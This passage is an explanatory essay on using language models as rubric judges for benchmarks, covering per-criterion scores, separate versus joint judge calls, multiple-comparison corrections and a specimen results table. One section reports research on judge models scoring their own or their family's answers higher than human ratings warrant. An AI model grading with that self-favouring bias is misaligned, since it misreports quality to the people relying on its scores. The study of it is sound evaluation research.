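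In OpenAI's GDPval (2025), models produce work such as reports and slide decks, and experienced professionals compare it with a human expert's work without knowing who made which. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was especially good at presentation, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was especially good at accuracy. A company that needed correct figures and had its own designers might have preferred GPT-5, even though it came second overall.

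GDPval's main result is still one rate of wins and ties per model. OpenAI mentions a trade-off between presentation and accuracy, but without a separate score for each, readers can't apply their own weights.

### Finding the criterion that went wrong

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source program that sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call and records a verdict and a short explanation. Two of the paper's tests show how a respectable overall figure can hide a bad criterion.

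In the first, Gemini 3 Flash judged, among other things, whether each of 100 chatbot answers was too brief, too verbose or about right. It matched the reference label 81% of the time, but it identified 70% of the answers that were too brief and only 14% of those that were too verbose (about 2 out of 14). Its overall accuracy looked good because 66 of the 100 answers were about the right length. A benchmark that used this judge to reward brevity would mostly fail to penalise padding, and checking the overall score probably wouldn't reveal the problem.

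The 14% figure is uncertain because a language model wrote both the conversations and the reference labels, and because there were only 14 verbose answers. The figure would still be a good reason to test the criterion on more answers before using it.

The second test used university chemistry exams that teaching assistants had marked against 27 yes-or-no criteria. The judge agreed with the teaching assistants on 81% of decisions overall. On one criterion, which gave credit for partly explaining how ionization energy relates to potential energy, it agreed on only 5 of 32 answers. It tended to give credit where they hadn't.

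The rubric also had a criterion for a full explanation, worth about twice as much. A full explanation includes a partial one, so the judge may have given credit under both criteria while the assistants gave it under only one. If so, adding a sentence that tells the judge not to award both would fix the problem.

### Favouring itself on some criteria

A judge shows self-bias if it scores its own answers higher than equally good answers from other models. Its answers may also score higher because they are better, so *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compares the judge's scores with scores from people.

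Nine models answered 596 prompts, and the same nine models scored all 5,364 answers on completeness, conciseness, logical robustness, logical correctness, helpfulness and faithfulness. Three trained people also scored every answer on every criterion. The researchers then fitted this regression:

$$\tilde{S} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,\text{own} + \lambda_F\,\text{family} + \eta_d + \varepsilon$$

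The left side is judge *j*'s score for an answer, and *S* is the average human score. *δ* adjusts for how lenient or strict the judge generally is, *β* measures how closely the judge follows the human scores, and *η* adjusts for criteria that tend to get higher marks. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so *γ* is the self-bias. "Family" is 1 if another model in the judge's family wrote the answer, such as a different version of Claude when the judge is Claude, and 0 otherwise. The remaining terms are a constant and an error.

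In the paper's example, *β* is 0.8, *γ* is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If two answers each have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives 0.40 to the other model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

Across all criteria, the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. When Spiliopoulou and colleagues fitted the regression separately for each criterion, they found that the bias was higher than usual on logical correctness for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on faithfulness for Mistral Large. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down on faithfulness, although people saw little difference between the models.

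Although the bias is small, a judge could change which of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o ranks higher by favouring itself. The scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1, and the gap between these two models was 0.02, about the size of the bias. If a judge favours itself mainly on correctness, readers should be most cautious about the correctness scores, which many will consider the most important.

Readers can't work any of this out from published scores alone, because the calculation also needs human scores for the same answers. The human scores were imperfect too. All three people gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.28. If people missed a real strength in a model's answers, the regression would count the judge's credit for it as bias. The main pattern still held when the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from judges from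 other families.

### How one score affects the next

A benchmark can get per-criterion scores by having the judge score every criterion in one call or by making a separate call for each. The choice matters because a language model generates each word based on all the text before it, including any scores it has already given. If the judge has just scored an answer 2 out of 5 for language, that 2 can influence the score it gives for accuracy in the same call.

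Separate calls remove the earlier mark, but they don't fully prevent halo effects, because the judge still reads the whole answer each time.

Wu and Aji also asked GPT-4 for all three verdicts in one call, with an instruction to judge each criterion independently. These are the accuracy ratings from both methods:

| Version | Separate calls | One call |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 50 words | 1158 | 1146 |
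| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1120 | 1221 |
| Grammar mistakes, 100 words | 1018 | 911 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 993 | 1054 |

When the judge scored all the criteria in one call, a longer answer with a factual error moved above a short correct answer on accuracy, and the answers with several minor errors moved above the ungrammatical ones. Both changes would be expected if helpfulness and language had influenced the accuracy scores. The ranking on language was the same with either method.

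Together with Sunkavalli's essay study, this is reasonable evidence that separate calls make the scores more distinct, but it doesn't show whether they make the scores more accurate.

### Tests of separate and joint scoring

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026) reports the best test of accuracy. Three judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) scored answers from seven benchmarks with human labels, divided into nine sets. Each judge made 5,003 decisions, first with one call per criterion and then with one call for the whole rubric. Both methods produced a verdict on every criterion, and accuracy was how often these verdicts matched the human labels.

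With three judges and nine sets, there are 27 comparisons between the methods. Sixteen showed no difference larger than 5 points, seven were inconclusive, and four showed a statistically significant difference. Two of those four favoured separate calls:

- Luna was 5.3 points more accurate with separate calls on answers to questions from a Reddit forum.
- Gemini was 4.5 points more accurate with separate calls on a set of assistant replies.
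- Luna was 5.9 points more accurate with the whole rubric on essays by English learners.
- Gemini was 6.1 points more accurate with the whole rubric on the same essays.

Only the two essay results remained significant under the paper's main correction for the number of comparisons. In those, the whole-rubric method raised Luna's accuracy only from 14% to 20% and Gemini's from 30% to 36%. Both judges marked the essays much more harshly than people did, but less so with the whole rubric, so the improvement may partly reflect leniency. Without the essays, the study found no clear overall difference between the methods for any judge.

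*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, is less favourable to splitting criteria. It compared one call that returns an overall grade with a method called criteria decomposition. In this method, a language model split the original rubric into a hierarchy of smaller criteria, and a computer search chose their weights using 85 artificial examples. The judge's marks on those criteria then produced a combined grade.

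The researchers tested five judges on 235 school essays and on answers to harmful requests. They measured error as the average distance from experts' overall grades, adjusted for the length of the scale. The single rubric had lower error in all ten combinations of judge and task. On the essays, GPT-4o's error was 0.119 with the single rubric and 0.155 with decomposition, while GPT-4.1's barely changed (0.134 and 0.136). On harmful requests, decomposition raised GPT-4.1's error from 0.098 to 0.235.

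This is good evidence against replacing an overall grade with a total built this way. It is weaker evidence about whether the judge scored individual criteria correctly, because the comparison was with overall grades. The generated criteria may have been poor, or the artificial examples may have led to the wrong weights. Either would make the total worse even if the judge applied every criterion perfectly.

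RAND also tested a method closer to simply scoring each criterion separately. The rubric for a set of 48 biology answers already listed between 1 and 22 required items per question, and the judge checked each item in its own call. This reduced the error for three smaller models, most for Claude 3.5 Haiku (from 0.263 to 0.155), but increased it slightly for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. On a second biology task, checking items separately increased the error for all five models. Most of these differences are within the margin of error. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models may be less able to handle many items at once.

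Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, check reports from three AI research assistants against 931 yes-or-no criteria, one criterion per call. The judges gave the same verdict in 78.5% of 2,793 cases. Cohen's κ was 0.532 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

That is only moderate agreement. In 452 of the 600 cases where the judges disagreed, Gemini said the report met the criterion and Claude said it didn't. They disagreed on 27.9% of criteria that called for critical analysis, compared with 21.5% overall. Both judges put the three assistants in the same order on average, so someone who saw only the ranking wouldn't know how often they disagreed.

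The judges never scored the whole rubric at once, so the κ of 0.532 doesn't show whether separate calls work better. It also doesn't measure accuracy. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets that used graded scales.

| Study | What it compared | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Aji | Three calls and one call | Accuracy ratings of answers with known faults | Separate calls did better |
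| *Decision Models* | One call per criterion and one per rubric | Accuracy on each criterion | Mostly little or no difference |
| Dev and colleagues | One overall grade and a total from smaller criteria | Accuracy of the overall grade | The overall grade did better |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Two judges, both with separate calls | Agreement, and where it breaks down | κ = 0.532 |

Benchmark developers can get both a good overall grade and useful diagnosis by asking the judge for an overall verdict in one call and for each criterion score in others, then publishing all the results. Errors in how the criterion scores are combined then don't affect the overall verdict, and researchers can compare it with those scores to estimate the judge's implicit weights.

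### Five objections

**The scores may be redundant.** Factor collapse can leave five criterion scores with little more information than one. Human scores can be redundant too. In HelpSteer2, a dataset of assistant replies rated by people, correctness and overall helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94.

Even with a correlation that high, correctness would still vary among replies with the same helpfulness score, by about a third as much as it does among all replies. Nobody can tell whether a benchmark's criteria are redundant until someone collects and compares the scores. If two criteria are redundant, the maintainers can merge their columns or rewrite a definition, and should do so before inviting readers to choose weights.

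Individual criterion scores are usually noisier than the overall score. Suppose each of five criterion scores has a margin of error of 4 points and the errors are unrelated. If the overall score is their average, its margin of error is 4/√5, or about 1.8 points. A 3-point lead could then be clear in the overall score but indistinguishable from noise on any one criterion.

The maintainers should publish the margin of error beside each score, and use more prompts if the margins are too wide to be useful. Halving a margin takes about four times as many prompts. Scores for some criteria may not be worth publishing. If the judge can't score understandability reliably, for example, the maintainers should say so and leave its scores out until they have a better definition.

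**Scoring each criterion separately costs more.** In the September 2026 comparison, using a separate call for each criterion took 4.9 times as many requests as scoring the whole rubric at once, but cost only 1.23 to 1.82 times as much. Most of the cost came from the text the judges wrote, and a judge has to reason about every criterion with either method. The extra cost for all 5,003 decisions was between about $0.80 and $9, depending on the judge.

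A benchmark that already collects a score for each criterion and then averages them can publish the scores at almost no extra cost. The cost would rise more for a benchmark whose judge returns a single label, because the judge would have to produce additional verdicts. Scoring the criteria on a random sample of prompts could limit that cost, but the margins of error would be wider.

**Developers will quote the criteria on which their model ranks first.** If ten equally good models are scored on five unrelated criteria, each has a 41% chance of ranking first on at least one by luck, so about four of the ten could advertise a first place.

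Developers can already quote results selectively by choosing which benchmark to cite. A full table at least makes the claim easy to check, because it shows the other four scores next to the winning one. Maintainers can help by naming the main score before they see the results, and by listing models as tied when the data can't separate them, since a first place shared with several other models makes a poor advertisement.

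Most people will probably look only at the overall rank, so a benchmark should keep one. The per-criterion scores are for buyers with particular needs, researchers who check the judge, and developers trying to improve a model.

Rao and Callison-Burch give an example of the last use. They had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, review ten scientific papers, and graded the reviews on ten criteria. Another model then rewrote Llama's instructions using the list of failed criteria, which the average score alone wouldn't have provided. The average rose from 0.47 to 0.85. The same judge supplied the feedback and the final grade, which may have inflated the gain, but scores on a fresh set of reviews also rose from 0.58 to 0.74 under a second judge.

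### Why more scores mean more false differences

Publishing more scores also gives people more chances to mistake luck for a real difference. Ten models make 45 pairs. With five criteria, the number of possible comparisons is

$$\binom{10}{2} \times 5 = 45 \times 5 = 225$$

Testing at the 5% level means accepting a 5% chance of declaring a difference where there is none. If all ten models were equally good on every criterion, the 225 comparisons would still produce about eleven false differences on average (225 × 0.05 = 11.25). A single overall score has the same problem on a smaller scale, with about two false differences among its 45 pairs.

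The average of 11.25 holds even though the comparisons aren't independent. If one model scores high on accuracy by chance, it may appear to beat several others at once, so false differences tend to come in clusters. In practice some models really will differ, which leaves fewer chances for a false difference.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 225 comparisons, each p-value must be below 0.05/225, or about 0.02%. If the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of 1.5 points, the gap must be about 5.5 points to be significant, compared with about 2.9 points for a single planned comparison.

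Holm's method is a little less strict and gives the same protection. It sorts the results from strongest to weakest, tests the first against 0.05/225, the second against 0.05/224 and so on, and stops at the first failure. This correction reduced four significant differences to two in the comparison of separate and joint scoring.

This is also a reason for some caution about the self-bias results from Spiliopoulou and colleagues. With nine judges and six criteria, the paper reports 54 estimates. At the 10% significance level it uses for its main results, about five would look significant even if no judge were biased. The higher bias on correctness is more believable than an isolated result because it appears in several judges, but benchmark maintainers should test their own judge before adjusting scores.

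A reader can avoid most of the problem by deciding what to compare before looking at the table. Choosing between two models on accuracy takes one comparison, so there is no need to correct for the other 224. A reader who scans the whole table for the largest gap does need to correct for all 225.

### A specimen results table

The following table shows scores from 0 to 100 for three invented models. The ± figures are 95% margins of error. Model P comes from the same developer as the judge.

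| | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Brevity | Total | Possible ranks | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight** | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | – | – | – |
| **Model P** | 84 ± 3 | 71 ± 3 | 78 ± 4 | 64 ± 4 | 74.3 ± 2 | 1–3 | 310 |
| **Model Q** | 76 ± 3 | 80 ± 3 | 79 ± 4 | 52 ± 4 | 71.8 ± 2 | 1–3 | 520 |
| **Model R** | 70 ± 3 | 69 ± 3 | 77 ± 4 | 66 ± 4 | 70.5 ± 2 | 1–3 | 290 |
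| **Verdicts that change on a rerun** | 6% | 9% | 15% | 8% | – | – | – |
| **Agreement with people (κ)** | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.57 | – | – | – |
| **Extra points for the judge's own family** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |

The table needs a column for each criterion, one for the total, and one for the ranks that the margins of error allow. It should also include average response length, which helps readers interpret the scores for completeness and brevity. The rows below the models describe the judge, with a separate figure for each criterion. A note should give the number of prompts, the number of comparisons used to determine the possible ranks, and whether the judge scored the criteria in separate calls.

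Comparing three pairs of models on five scores (four criteria and the total) makes 15 comparisons. If we apply a Bonferroni correction and treat the models' errors as independent, two models need to differ by about 4.2 points on the total, 6.4 on accuracy or completeness, and 8.5 on clarity or brevity for the difference to be significant. No pair differs by that much on the total, so any of the three models could be first. But Q scores clearly higher than P on completeness and clearly lower on brevity.

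P also leads Q on accuracy by 8 points, which passes the threshold, but subtracting the 2 extra points the judge gives its own family leaves a lead of 6, which is below it. The clarity scores are nearly the same for all three models, and the judge agrees with people about clarity only slightly better than chance, so a careful reader would ignore that column.

The developer of the voice assistant might raise the weight on brevity to 40% and give the other criteria 20% each. P would then score 72.2, R 69.6 and Q 67.8, which moves Q from second place to last.
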